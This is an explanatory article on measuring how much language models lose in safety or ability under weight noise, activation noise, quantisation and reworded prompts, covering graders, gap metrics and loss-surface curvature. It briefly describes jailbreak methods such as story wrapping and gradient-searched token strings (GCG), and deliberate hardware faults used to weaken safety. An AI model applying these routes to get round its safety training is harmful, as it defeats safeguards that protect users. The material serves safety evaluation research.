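# The robustness gap in language models: how much safety or performance is lost under perturbation, and what happens when training minimises that loss

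## What is perturbed, and what is compared

A robustness gap is how much worse a language model does after a perturbation than before it. The perturbation may be random noise in the model's internal numbers, rounding of those numbers to save memory, or a change in the wording of a request. It may reduce the model's general ability or its safety. For example, a chatbot that refuses a request for bomb-making instructions may answer it after its internal numbers are rounded. Researchers use these gaps to compare models, and some train models to have smaller gaps.

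### Weights, activations and loss

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, the model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in a text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again. A prompt is the text a user supplies, and the reply is the model's continuation of it.

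A language model turns text into probabilities by doing arithmetic on two sorts of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. The activations are the intermediate results that the network computes, layer by layer, as it processes a particular text. A change to the weights therefore affects every later conversation, whereas a change to the activations affects only the computation in which it is made.

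Training uses the loss to measure a model's error. At each position in a training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, which is known from the text. The loss is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, and the loss for a text is the average over its tokens. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A training step computes the gradient by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss through the layers, and then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. For a fixed text, the loss depends on the weights, so it can also be computed after the weights are perturbed.

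Developers usually train language models in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text, and in instruction tuning it learns to answer questions and follow commands. Most safety training happens in the last stage, preference alignment. Each training example is a prompt with two possible continuations, one of which people have marked as better, and training makes the model more likely to produce that one. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a user who asks how to embezzle money. The preferred reply says that embezzling is a felony and declines to help, while the rejected reply suggests starting with fake expense reports. Training on enough such pairs teaches the model to refuse harmful requests in general.

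In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe safety training as a set of relatively small, targeted adjustments to the weights. Most of what the model learned about expense fraud in pretraining is still there. They conjecture that the boundary between refusing and complying may be sharp, so that a small change can make the model comply.

### Four kinds of perturbation

A perturbation is a change of a stated size or type to a model's weights, activations or prompt. The clean measurement is the one made without the perturbation.

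**Noise added to weights.** The experimenter adds a separate random number, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, to each weight. Liu and colleagues do this to all the parameters at once, with a scale σ that sets the typical size of the change. Such noise is mostly used by researchers as a stress test for accidental changes, among which Liu and colleagues name hardware faults and other modifications after safety training. It only roughly approximates a hardware fault, because a faulty memory cell would alter a few weights, perhaps by a lot, whereas Gaussian noise alters all of them a little. An attacker who can edit the weights has little reason to use random noise, since more direct methods exist, such as further training on harmful examples.

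**Noise added to activations.** This perturbation leaves the weights intact and adds noise to the hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. Liu and colleagues scale the noise to the activations, so α = 0.10 means its standard deviation is one tenth of theirs. This too is mostly a laboratory test, though faulty hardware could disturb a running computation by accident, and someone could also cause faults on purpose. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that weakened the safety behaviour of quantised models by causing such faults deliberately.

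**Quantisation** stores weights or activations with fewer bits. Sixteen bits can encode 65,536 values but four bits only 16, so each number has to be rounded to one of the few values available. In the usual shorthand, W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W4A4 means four bits for both. Whoever runs the model chooses quantisation to save money. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take about 16 gigabytes at sixteen bits and about 4 gigabytes at four bits. Any damage to safety is an unintended side effect. Unlike noise, rounding errors follow from the weights and the rounding method, so repeating a deterministic procedure gives the same errors.

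**A reworded or wrapped prompt.** This is the only one of the four kinds of perturbation that anyone with a chat window can apply, and it can happen by accident or on purpose. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies the accidental kind in agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. It alters one of four inputs (the user's message, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier, or the tool descriptions) by removing information, adding irrelevant information or making some of it wrong. One of its examples of such a problem in real use is an outdated policy document that leads a customer-service agent to approve a refund the current rules forbid.

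Attackers write jailbreak prompts to get round a model's safety training. They wrap a harmful request in a story or a role-play, or they use a program to search for a string of odd-looking tokens that makes the model comply. The best-known such program, GCG, uses gradients to find text that raises the probability of a chosen harmful reply. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a standard test set of harmful requests, points out that these attacks differ from the perturbations in earlier robustness research, which were mostly bounded changes that preserve an input's meaning, because an attacker may write anything. Researchers can express the size of weight noise as a number, but they can usually describe a jailbreak prompt only by its type.

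### How researchers score safety

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which a grader judges that the model complied. Mazeika and colleagues write it, for N test prompts x₁ … x_N that aim at a harmful behaviour y, as

ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(f(xᵢ), y),

where f(xᵢ) is the model's reply and c is the grader, which returns 1 for compliance and 0 otherwise. The name has stuck even where there is no attacker and the only disturbance is noise or rounding.

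Everything difficult about the formula is in c. Liu and colleagues report three graders side by side, and they work quite differently.

The first is the HarmBench classifier, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned. It takes a description of the harmful behaviour and the reply, and classifies whether the reply is an instance of that behaviour. Vague replies and replies that merely discuss the subject do not count. A clear attempt counts even if it fails, so that the model's safety is measured separately from its skill. For example, if the request was for a keylogger (a program that secretly records keystrokes) and the reply contains a buggy one, the attack succeeded.

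Llama Guard is a moderation model that Meta built to filter the traffic of chat services. Its input is a list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the chat model's (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023, *Llama Guard*). It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories violated. The version that Liu and colleagues use has 14 categories, according to Microsoft's catalogue page, *Llama Guard 3 8B*. The verdict is about whether the text is unsafe, which is not quite the same as whether the chat model did what the user wanted.

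The AdvBench-style check, named after an earlier set of harmful requests, searches the reply for stock refusal phrases, without using a model, and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of 37 phrases, which includes "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI", but also "Hello!", "never" and "is not". The check would therefore count a recipe for explosives as a refusal if a safety warning in it used the word "never", and would treat a page of gibberish as compliance if it contained none of the phrases.

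Mazeika and colleagues compared these graders with human labels. Their own classifier agreed with people 93% of the time, the refusal check 70%, and the original Llama Guard 67%. They also tested the graders on replies chosen to be hard to grade. On random harmless paragraphs, the refusal check was right only 28% of the time, against 98% for their classifier and 99% for Llama Guard. On replies that open with a refusal and then comply, the refusal check was right 45% of the time, Llama Guard 51%, and their classifier 96%. The comparison somewhat favours their classifier, because the human labellers applied the same criteria used to build it.

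Wan and colleagues got a different ranking. They ran eight graders on the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models under GCG attack, and one of the researchers labelled every reply by hand. By those labels the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests for one model and 5.0% for the other, while the graders' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Of the 48 replies labelled harmful, Llama Guard 3 missed 3, the refusal check 7 and the HarmBench classifier 21, including many replies to requests for fake news or fake reviews. But the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged only 6 replies as harmful, against 20 for Llama Guard 3 and 27 for the refusal check. The labels come from only one annotator and include only 48 successes, but the results still make it hard to call any of the three simply the most accurate.

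Reply length is a smaller source of error. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens the model generates can shift the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30% when the grader is a phrase check. A comparison between clean and perturbed replies therefore has to keep that number fixed.

### General ability

A model can also stop giving harmful answers because it can no longer answer anything, so researchers report a measure of general ability alongside the ASR.

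One such measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts ordinary text it has not seen. For a text of n tokens, perplexity is the probability the model assigns to the whole text, raised to the power −1/n, or equivalently the exponential of the average loss per token in natural logarithms. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens, so lower is better. Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing perplexities between models that split text into tokens differently. This problem does not arise when comparing a model with a perturbed copy of itself.

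The other measure is task accuracy, the share of test questions the model gets right. MMLU, a common test, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 areas, including law and medicine. Liu and colleagues average accuracy over 11 such tasks and measure perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard collection of text from Wikipedia.

### The subtraction

The robustness gap is the perturbed loss, or the perturbed rate of bad behaviour, minus the clean one. For metrics where a higher score is better, such as accuracy, it is clean minus perturbed, so a larger gap always means that the model loses more under perturbation. For example, Liu and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an attack success rate of 10.7% when clean and 21.0% under W4A16 quantisation, as measured by the HarmBench classifier, a gap of 10.3 percentage points.

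People measure the gap partly because the clean score does not reveal it. Xu and colleagues tested two models, Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max, that both scored 64.0 on a set of professional office tasks. When the inputs contained faulty information, Hunyuan's score fell to 54.1 and Qwen's to 36.4. The perturbed score alone does not reveal the gap either, because a model that does badly under noise may do just as badly without it. Training also needs a quantity to minimise, so Liu and colleagues define their version of the gap on the loss.

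The subtraction inherits whatever is wrong with the grader. If a grader makes the same mistakes on clean and perturbed replies, many of them cancel. Under a severe perturbation there is no reason to expect that. The most extreme case in Liu and colleagues' results is Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, under W4A4 quantisation:

| Grader | Clean ASR | ASR under W4A4 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
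| HarmBench classifier | 29.7% | 0.0% | −29.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 30.7% | 72.3% | +41.7 |
| Refusal phrases | 33.3% | 100.0% | +66.7 |

Quantisation made the model perfectly safe judging by the first row, but erased its safety training judging by the last. Perplexity rose from 7.6 to 3,232 and average task accuracy fell from 68% to 31%, so the model was presumably producing incoherent text, which neither contains an apology nor carries out a request.

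## How the robustness gap is defined

Liu and colleagues define the gap on the loss, for random noise in the weights:

Rob_ρ(θ) = E_v[f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ), with v ~ N(0, I_d).

Here θ is the list of the model's d weights, and f(θ) is the clean loss, which is the loss on the safety training data with those weights. The noise v is another list of d numbers, each drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scale ρ sets the size of the noise, so at ρ = 0.001 a typical weight moves by about 0.001. E_v is the average over all possible draws of v, which in practice is estimated from a few of them. Suppose the clean loss is 0.40 and four draws give losses of 0.45, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.75. The perturbed loss is then about 0.60 and the gap about 0.20. Despite the name Rob, a larger value means a less robust model.

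Liu and colleagues also do this subtraction one layer at a time. They add noise to a single layer, or quantise it, and record how much the loss on safety data rises. They use the results to choose which layers to train further.

### Average noise and the worst case

The worst-case gap replaces the average with a maximum:

max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ρ} f(θ + δ) − f(θ).

δ is any change to the weights and ‖δ‖ is its size, usually its length as a vector, so the first term is the highest loss anywhere within distance ρ of the trained weights. Researchers usually call this quantity sharpness. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, set the average and worst-case forms side by side and define both at any weights, whether or not training has reached a minimum. The worst-case gap is never negative, because δ = 0 is one of the allowed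 changes. The average gap can be negative, if the noise happens to move the model towards lower loss on average.

The symbol ρ means different things in the two formulas. In the worst-case formula it is the greatest total distance the weights may move, while in the average formula it is the typical movement of each weight, which makes the total distance about ρ√d. For a model with 8 billion weights, √d is about 89,000, so setting ρ = 0.001 limits the total distance to 0.001 in the worst-case formula but gives a distance of about 89 in the average formula. With the same ρ, the average gap can therefore exceed the worst-case gap. The worst-case gap can be relied on to be the larger one only if both perturbations cover a similar distance. The difference between the gaps is then largest for a model in which only a few directions among billions cause large losses, because random noise hardly moves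 the weights along any one of them.

The average gap is also easier to measure than the maximum, because a few random draws give an unbiased estimate. Finding the maximum requires a search. Andriushchenko and colleagues use an automatic gradient ascent method and find that it typically converges within 20 steps, but a search can only give a lower bound on the true maximum.

Both forms of the gap can change when the weights are rescaled, even if the model's behaviour doesn't. In some networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged. Noise of a fixed size is then ten times smaller relative to the first layer's weights and ten times larger relative to the second's, so the gap changes. Adaptive sharpness, a remedy that Andriushchenko and colleagues study, makes the perturbation of each weight proportional to that weight's size.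 Rob_ρ uses the same ρ for every weight. This is probably harmless when comparing a model before and after a little more training, but less so when comparing models from different developers.

### The same subtraction for prompts and behaviour

For a prompt x with altered versions x′, the average gap is the loss on x′, averaged over the versions, minus the loss on x. The worst-case gap instead uses the version with the highest loss. Both require the researcher to specify which versions count. Maloyan's doctoral thesis on variations in input text, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), gives three ways to limit them: by the number of tokens replaced, by the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced, or by a distance between numerical representations of the two texts' meanings. A typo is a small change by the first two measures, but a paraphrase may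 be a large change by both and still a small one by the third.

For behaviour, the average gap is the attack success rate (ASR) on perturbed requests minus the ASR on clean ones. In the worst-case version, a request counts as a failure if the model complies with any altered form of it.

Rob_ρ thus reflects five choices, each of which other measures make differently:

| Choice | Rob_ρ | Alternative |
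|---|---|---|
| Which perturbation counts | the average over random draws | the worst in a set |
| How to compare with the clean result | difference | ratio |
| How to treat improvements | as negative numbers | as absolute values |
| When to compare | after averaging over the data | item by item |
| What to measure | loss | behaviour |

The size of a rise in loss does not determine whether a model's behaviour changes. For example, suppose a model decides whether to refuse with its first token, and always picks the more probable option. If noise lowers the probability of refusal from 0.99 to 0.60, the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.51, but the model still refuses. If noise lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49, the loss rises by only 0.04, but the model now complies. Liu and colleagues state their theory in terms of the loss gap but report attack success rates in their tables, so their experiments test the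 theory only indirectly.

*Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of altered prompts, reports signed changes from the clean score, which show when a perturbation helps. In Liu and colleagues' results, for example, W4A16 quantisation lowered the ASR of Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 29.7% to 27.7% by the HarmBench classifier, a gap of −2.0 points. Averaging that with a gap of +2.0 from another model would give zero. Using absolute values prevents this cancellation but counts an accidental gain in safety as damage.

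### Ratios and the Performance Drop Rate

The most common ratio is the Performance Drop Rate (PDR):

PDR = 1 − perturbed score / clean score.

*PromptRobust* (2023), a benchmark of adversarial prompts, introduced the performance drop rate (PDR) because absolute drops may not be comparable across tasks with different metrics and models with different clean scores. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% gives a PDR of 11%, and a fall from 30% to 20% gives 33%, although both are drops of 10 points. A negative PDR means that the perturbation improved the score.

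The PDR depends on whether the ratio is taken before or after averaging. *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (2024) adds up the scores over each whole test set and then divides. It also requires every clean item to have exactly one perturbed counterpart, so that a different mix of questions is not mistaken for a loss of robustness. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) examines the effect of calculating the ratio for each item and then averaging. An item whose score falls from 0.8 to 0.1 has a PDR of 0.875, and one whose score rises from 0.1 to 0.8 has a PDR of −7. These average about −3.1, an apparent improvement of more than 300%, even though the average score is unchanged and the PDR for the pair as a whole is zero. The item-level ratio is also undefined whenever the clean score is 0 and the perturbed score is not.

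Scores with no natural zero pose a further problem, because the percentage drop depends on where zero is set. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?*, rated replies with a reward model, a model trained on preference data to score the quality of text. When they misspelled about a tenth of each question, the average score of Llama-7B fell from 22.6 to 20.3 and that of Beaver-7B from 43.2 to 39.0. Beaver lost more points (4.2 against 2.3) but had a lower drop rate, the share of the original score that is lost (9.7% against 10.2%). Wang and colleagues treat only the drop rate as evidence about robustness. But adding 10 to every score would change the drop rates to 7.9% for Beaver and 7.1% for Llama, reversing their order, without changing the ranking of replies or the number of points lost.

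An attack success rate does have a natural zero, but one can still take the ratio of either the harmful answers or the safe ones. Consider two hypothetical models:

| | Clean ASR | Perturbed ASR | Difference | Relative fall in safe answers | Ratio of ASRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 2% | 6% | 4 points | 4.1% | 3 |
| Model D | 30% | 45% | 15 points | 21.4% | 1.5 |

Model C's safe answers fall from 98% to 94%, a relative drop of 4.1% (4/98). Model D's fall from 70% to 55%, a relative drop of 21.4% (15/70). This relative drop is the PDR with the refusal rate as the score, which is how *Robustness Over Time* (2023) applies it to jailbreaks. Model C is more robust by the PDR and by the difference, but Model D is more robust by the ratio of ASRs.

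All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The difference in ASR is the right measure for estimating harm. If each model receives 1,000 harmful requests, the perturbation leads to 40 more harmful replies from C and 150 more from D. The ratio of ASRs is useful for judging how far a clean safety test can mislead. C's clean test understates its perturbed ASR by a factor of three, and D's by a factor of 1.5. But the ratio becomes unstable as the clean rate approaches zero, where one or two extra failures can double it, so it tends to penalise the safest models.

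The same reversal occurs in real data. The stronger weight noise (σ = 2) raised the ASR of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 10.7% to 16.7% by the HarmBench classifier. After Liu and colleagues gave the model 100 further steps of ordinary safety training, the same noise raised it from 6.7% to 12.0%. The difference shrank slightly, from 6.0 to 5.3 points, while the ratio grew from 1.6 to 1.8. Readers can calculate all of these measures from the two rates, but not from the ratio alone.

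An early definition of sharpness, by Keskar and colleagues, also had a denominator, dividing the worst-case rise in loss by one plus the clean loss. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) drops the clean loss from the denominator because the training error of neural networks is usually too small for it to make a significant difference.

### Flips that cancel out

Suppose a model complies with 20 of 100 harmful prompts. After a perturbation, it refuses 10 of those 20 and complies with 10 of the 80 it used to refuse. The attack success rate (ASR) is 20% before and after, so the gap is zero. Yet the outcome has changed on 20 prompts, a flip rate of 20%.

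In general, let a be the share of prompts that turn from refusal to compliance and b the share that turn the other way. Then

gap = a − b, flip rate = a + b.

The gap cannot be larger than the flip rate, and the two are equal only if every flip goes from refusal to compliance. The share a is half the sum of the flip rate and the gap, and the share b is half their difference. Even when the gap is zero, a matters for security because an attacker can get each harmful request in it answered by applying the perturbation.

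Some researchers count only changes from right to wrong answers. *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) quotes a definition of ASR that divides the number of successful attacks by the number of items the model answered correctly without perturbation. In the example, this gives 10 out of 80, or 12.5%, compared with 20% under the earlier definition.

When each prompt has more than two versions, robustness can be measured by how often all of them give the same result. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) ran each question in 24 configurations, which differed in wording, number of worked examples, added noise and sampling temperature. They count a question as robust only if all 24 outputs agree. This standard is demanding. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would be right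 in all 24 configurations on only about 48% of questions. On a set of film reviews, where the models were right 95% to 97% of the time, the outputs agreed on 81% to 94% of items, so the errors were far from independent.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare outputs rather than scores, partly because a constant score can hide inconsistency. For example, a model that gives a different wrong answer each time always scores zero. Consistent outputs aren't necessarily good, however, since a model that complies with every version of a harmful request is also consistent.

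### Comparing the outputs directly

A flip rate records a change only when the outcome crosses a line. Divergence measures compare the probabilities behind the outcome. The most common one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the clean output distribution p and the perturbed one q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) · ln(p(y)/q(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

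Changes on different prompts therefore cannot cancel out. Suppose that in the example with 100 prompts, each flip goes from a 90% chance of one outcome to a 90% chance of the other. Each of the 20 flipped prompts then has a KL divergence of 0.9 · ln(9) + 0.1 · ln(1/9), or about 1.76, whichever way it flipped. The other 80 contribute zero if their probabilities have not changed. The average KL divergence is therefore about 0.35, although the gap is still zero.

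However, a divergence does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. It is also positive for a model that becomes safer under noise or refuses in different words. KL also depends on the order of its arguments, and it is infinite if q gives zero probability to an output that p allows. Maloyan therefore uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mean of the KL divergences of p and q from their average. It is symmetric and, with base-2 logarithms, lies between 0 and 1.

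Even when changes cannot cancel each other out, averaging can dilute them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* that a summary may stay similar overall while a medical condition, a number or the conclusion changes, and that a measure over the whole text can hide this. If a 200-token reply changes at only one position, the Jensen–Shannon divergence averaged over its tokens is at most 1/200, or 0.005, even if the changed token is "not".

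### How the measures are related

Maloyan proves a result that links the gap in behaviour to the flip rate. It concerns a deterministic system, meaning one that always gives the same verdict for the same text. Let β be the clean rate of bad outputs, V the rate under attack, and R_class the share of prompts whose verdict stays the same under every allowed change to the text. Then 1 − R_class is a worst-case flip rate, the share of prompts for which at least one allowed change alters the verdict. If every attack stays within the allowed changes,

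V − β ≤ 1 − R_class.

The robustness gap, which is the attack success rate (ASR) under attack minus the clean ASR β, is at most the worst-case flip rate. Some prompts that produce a bad output under attack already produced one without it, and these make up at most β of all prompts. For the rest, the attack changed the verdict, so they count toward the worst-case flip rate. With a clean ASR of 2% and a worst-case flip rate of 5%, no attack covered by that flip rate can push the ASR above 7%.

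Maloyan also gives a simpler version, V ≤ 1 − R_class, which holds only if the model never misbehaves on clean inputs. Without that condition, the bound can fail. A model that complies with everything never changes its verdict, so 1 − R_class is zero, but V is 100%.

The bound is hard to use in practice because the worst-case flip rate covers every allowed change. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about two million variants that differ in a single token. A test that tries a few hundred of them will miss some flips and underestimate the rate, so a bound calculated from that estimate is no longer guaranteed. Jailbreaks and injected instructions usually fall outside the allowed changes, so the theorem does not apply to them. For these attacks, Maloyan proposes a curve fitted to data and presents it as a hypothesis.

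A second result is that when one deterministic component passes its output to another, the combined system is at least as robust as the first component alone. For example, a fixed grader gives identical replies identical verdicts, so its verdict can change no more often than the wording of the reply does.

Pinsker's inequality, an established result in probability theory, relates KL divergence to the probability of a bad reply. If p and q are the distributions over complete replies before and after a perturbation, that probability can change by at most √(KL(p‖q)/2). Suppose a model always opens with "Sorry" and refuses, or opens with "Sure" and complies. A change to the prompt shifts the probabilities of these openings from 99% and 1% to 60% and 40%, but doesn't affect how the reply continues after either word. The KL divergence over complete replies is 0.46, so the inequality allows a change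 of up to 48 percentage points, while the actual change is 39.

No such guarantee is known for the token-by-token measure that Maloyan proposes for generated text, and Maloyan leaves a rigorous bound as an open problem. The measure averages the Jensen–Shannon divergence over the tokens of the model's reply to the clean prompt. In the example, that reply begins with "Sorry", and after that word the two distributions are the same at every position. The average over a 200-token refusal is therefore about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the share of sampled replies that comply has risen from 1% to 40%.

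## What a gap in loss says about the loss surface

The loss surface is the loss as a function of the weights. With only two weights, it would be a landscape whose height is the loss. A robustness gap measures how much the loss rises when the weights move slightly from their trained values. For small perturbations, the slope and curvature of the surface determine both the average gap and the worst-case gap.

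### From curvature to gap

The slope of the surface is the gradient g. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes. For a model with 8 billion weights, the table would have 64 billion billion entries, which is too many to write out, but a few summary numbers are enough here.

The surface has d perpendicular directions along which it curves independently, and the eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along them. A large positive eigenvalue means the loss curves steeply upwards on both sides, a zero eigenvalue means the surface is flat or slopes in a straight line, and a negative eigenvalue means it curves downwards. The trace of H, the sum of its diagonal entries, equals the sum of its eigenvalues.

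For a small change δ to the weights, Taylor's formula gives

f(θ + δ) ≈ f(θ) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

To get the average gap, set δ = ρv and average over the noise v. The slope term vanishes, because each vᵢ is as likely to be positive as negative. The curvature term is a sum of products Hᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ. Those with i ≠ j average to zero because the draws are independent, and each vᵢ² averages to 1. Only the diagonal entries of H remain:

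Rob_ρ(θ) ≈ (ρ²/2) · tr(H).

Doubling the noise therefore quadruples the gap. The formula holds at any weights, and the gap is negative where the negative eigenvalues outweigh the positive ones.

When the weights are at a local minimum, the slope is zero, so the most harmful perturbation of length ρ lies along the direction of greatest curvature. The worst-case gap is then about (ρ²/2) · λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. *Surrogate Gap Minimization Improves Sharpness-Aware Training* (Zhuang, Gong and colleagues, 2022) proves this relation and builds a training method on it.

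Away from a minimum, the slope contributes more to the gap than the curvature does at small radii. The worst perturbation then points along the gradient, and the gap is about ρ times the gradient's length. If that length is 0.1 and λ_max is 10, the slope contributes more at any radius below 0.02. This case is more realistic for language models. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that pretraining usually stops where the gradient is small but not zero and some eigenvalues are negative. A worst-case gap measured at a very small radius may therefore reflect unfinished training rather than a sharp minimum.

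### Two surfaces with the same average gap

The average gap depends only on the sum of the eigenvalues, so very different surfaces can have the same average gap. For example, two surfaces in ten dimensions, each with a minimum at zero, can both have eigenvalues that sum to 10. The first is a trough with one eigenvalue of 10 and nine of 0, so its loss is 5x₁². The second is a bowl with ten eigenvalues of 1, so its loss is half the sum of the ten squared coordinates. With ρ = 0.1, the typical length of the noise is ρ√10, or about 0.32, and the worst-case gap below covers a ball of that radius.

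| | Trough | Bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | 10 | 10 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 10 | 1 |
| Average gap | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Worst-case gap within 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The surfaces have the same average gap, but the worst perturbation raises the loss ten times more in the trough. Measuring only the average gap would miss this difference in robustness. In general, for perturbations of the noise's typical length, the worst-case gap is the average gap times the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of H to the mean eigenvalue, d · λ_max / tr(H).

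The spread between individual draws gives a hint of the difference. In the trough, half of all draws raise the loss by less than 0.023, but one in twenty raises it by more than 0.19. In the bowl, the corresponding figures are 0.047 and 0.092. Reporting the spread as well as the mean requires no extra draws.

This hint becomes weak in models with billions of weights. If a model has 7 billion weights and its largest eigenvalue is a million times the mean, that eigenvalue contributes only 1/7,000 of the trace, so random draws give nearly identical losses. The worst-case gap is still a million times the average gap, as long as the Taylor approximation holds.

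Some evidence suggests that safety behaviour depends on a few steep directions. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated curvature for refusals of harmful requests and for answers to science questions. They used the Fisher matrix, a common substitute for the Hessian, computed from the gradients of the log-probability of the desired answer, and kept the 64 largest eigenvalues in each part of the network. In a model without their added safety training, the largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the total for refusals and 27% for science questions. In one of the last layers, it made up 72% for refusals and 22% for science questions. The surface for refusals is therefore more like the trough, and random noise would mostly miss its steepest direction.

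### Why one noise level is not enough

The Taylor formulas hold only for small perturbations, and you can't tell from a single measurement whether ρ was small enough. Chen and colleagues trained a language model with 127 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and measured its loss under increasing Gaussian noise. The clean loss was 3.05. The last column below extrapolates from the gap at a noise level of 0.010, assuming the gap grows with the square of the noise level.

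| Noise scale | Perturbed loss | Gap | Gap if quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.010 | 3.13 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.015 | 3.29 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0.020 | 3.68 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 0.025 | 4.62 | 1.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.035 | 7.41 | 4.36 | 0.98 |

The formula works up to about 0.010 and then fails badly. At 0.035 the true gap is more than four times the extrapolated one.

Even the ranking of two models can depend on the noise level. The same experiment included a model that Chen and colleagues trained with noise on its weights and one they trained with strong noise on its activations. At a noise scale of 0.030, the weight-noise model had the slightly larger gap (0.25 against 0.23), but at 0.035 it had the smaller one (0.41 against 0.49). Repeating the training might change these small differences, but they show how a comparison at one value of ρ can mislead.

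Liu and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct stay within the quadratic range, at least for ordinary text. The model's perplexity on WikiText-2 was 8.28 without noise and 10.43, 13.89 and 20.75 at noise scales of 1, 1.5 and 2. The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss, so the loss gaps are 0.230, 0.517 and 0.918. If the gap grows with the square of the noise scale, the first gap predicts 0.518 and 0.921 for the other two, both within 0.003 of the measured values.

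The attack success rate (ASR) of the same model did not follow that quadratic curve. Measured by the HarmBench classifier, it rose by 4, 5 and 6 points at the three noise levels, where a quadratic rise would have given 4, 9 and 16. Measured by Llama Guard 3, it rose by 2.7, 7.0 and 14.0 points, which is faster than quadratic. Curvature predicts how the loss changes, but the rate of harmful replies also depends on how close each reply was to switching from harmless to harmful, and on which classifier grades the replies.

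### Basins

The difference between loss and behaviour is clearest in the main experiment of Chen and colleagues. They tested the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model on general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and safety (AdvBench). For each model, they drew one random direction in weight space, moved the weights along it in small steps, and repeated the tests at every step.

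As the noise increased, the scores barely moved at first and then collapsed. Chen and colleagues call the region of stable scores a basin. Qwen2.5-7B kept a perfect safety score up to a noise scale of 0.001, and its mathematics and general knowledge scores stayed at 0.84 and 0.76 up to 0.0015. At least for programming, the drop at the edge of the basin was more gradual than sudden. The programming score was 0.88 without noise, 0.86 at a noise scale of 0.002, 0.74 at 0.004, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006.

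Basin width varied with the model and the skill. The safety basin was about as wide as the general-knowledge basin in Llama and Qwen, but much narrower in the Mistral model. Larger models had wider basins. Qwen2.5-0.5B hardly had one, and Qwen2.5-32B's was nearly twice as wide as Qwen2.5-7B's.

The loss can vary inside a basin where test scores are flat. When Chen and colleagues used a test based on the probabilities of answers instead of written replies, the surface was smooth, with no flat floor. Test scores stay flat partly because they change only when an answer changes from right to wrong. Chen and colleagues argue that this does not fully explain the basin, because the wording of answers changes well inside it. They asked Qwen2.5-7B for a plan to hack a government database, always choosing the most probable next token so that only the weight noise could alter the reply. Nine perturbed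 copies of the model all refused, in different words.

One random direction per plot is weak evidence about a space with billions of dimensions, so Chen and colleagues added a statistical test with 100,000 samples. For Qwen2.5-7B, they concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the AdvBench safety score unchanged at a noise scale of 0.01. This is hard to reconcile with the programming scores, which reach zero at 0.006, so the existence of basins is better supported than their exact width.

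Liu and colleagues found no stable region for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its attack success rate (ASR) had already risen at the smallest weight noise they tried, which may have been too strong to reveal a stable region. Their test was also harder because the model complied with about a tenth of the requests even without noise, and small changes can easily turn refusals into compliance when the model is already that close to complying.

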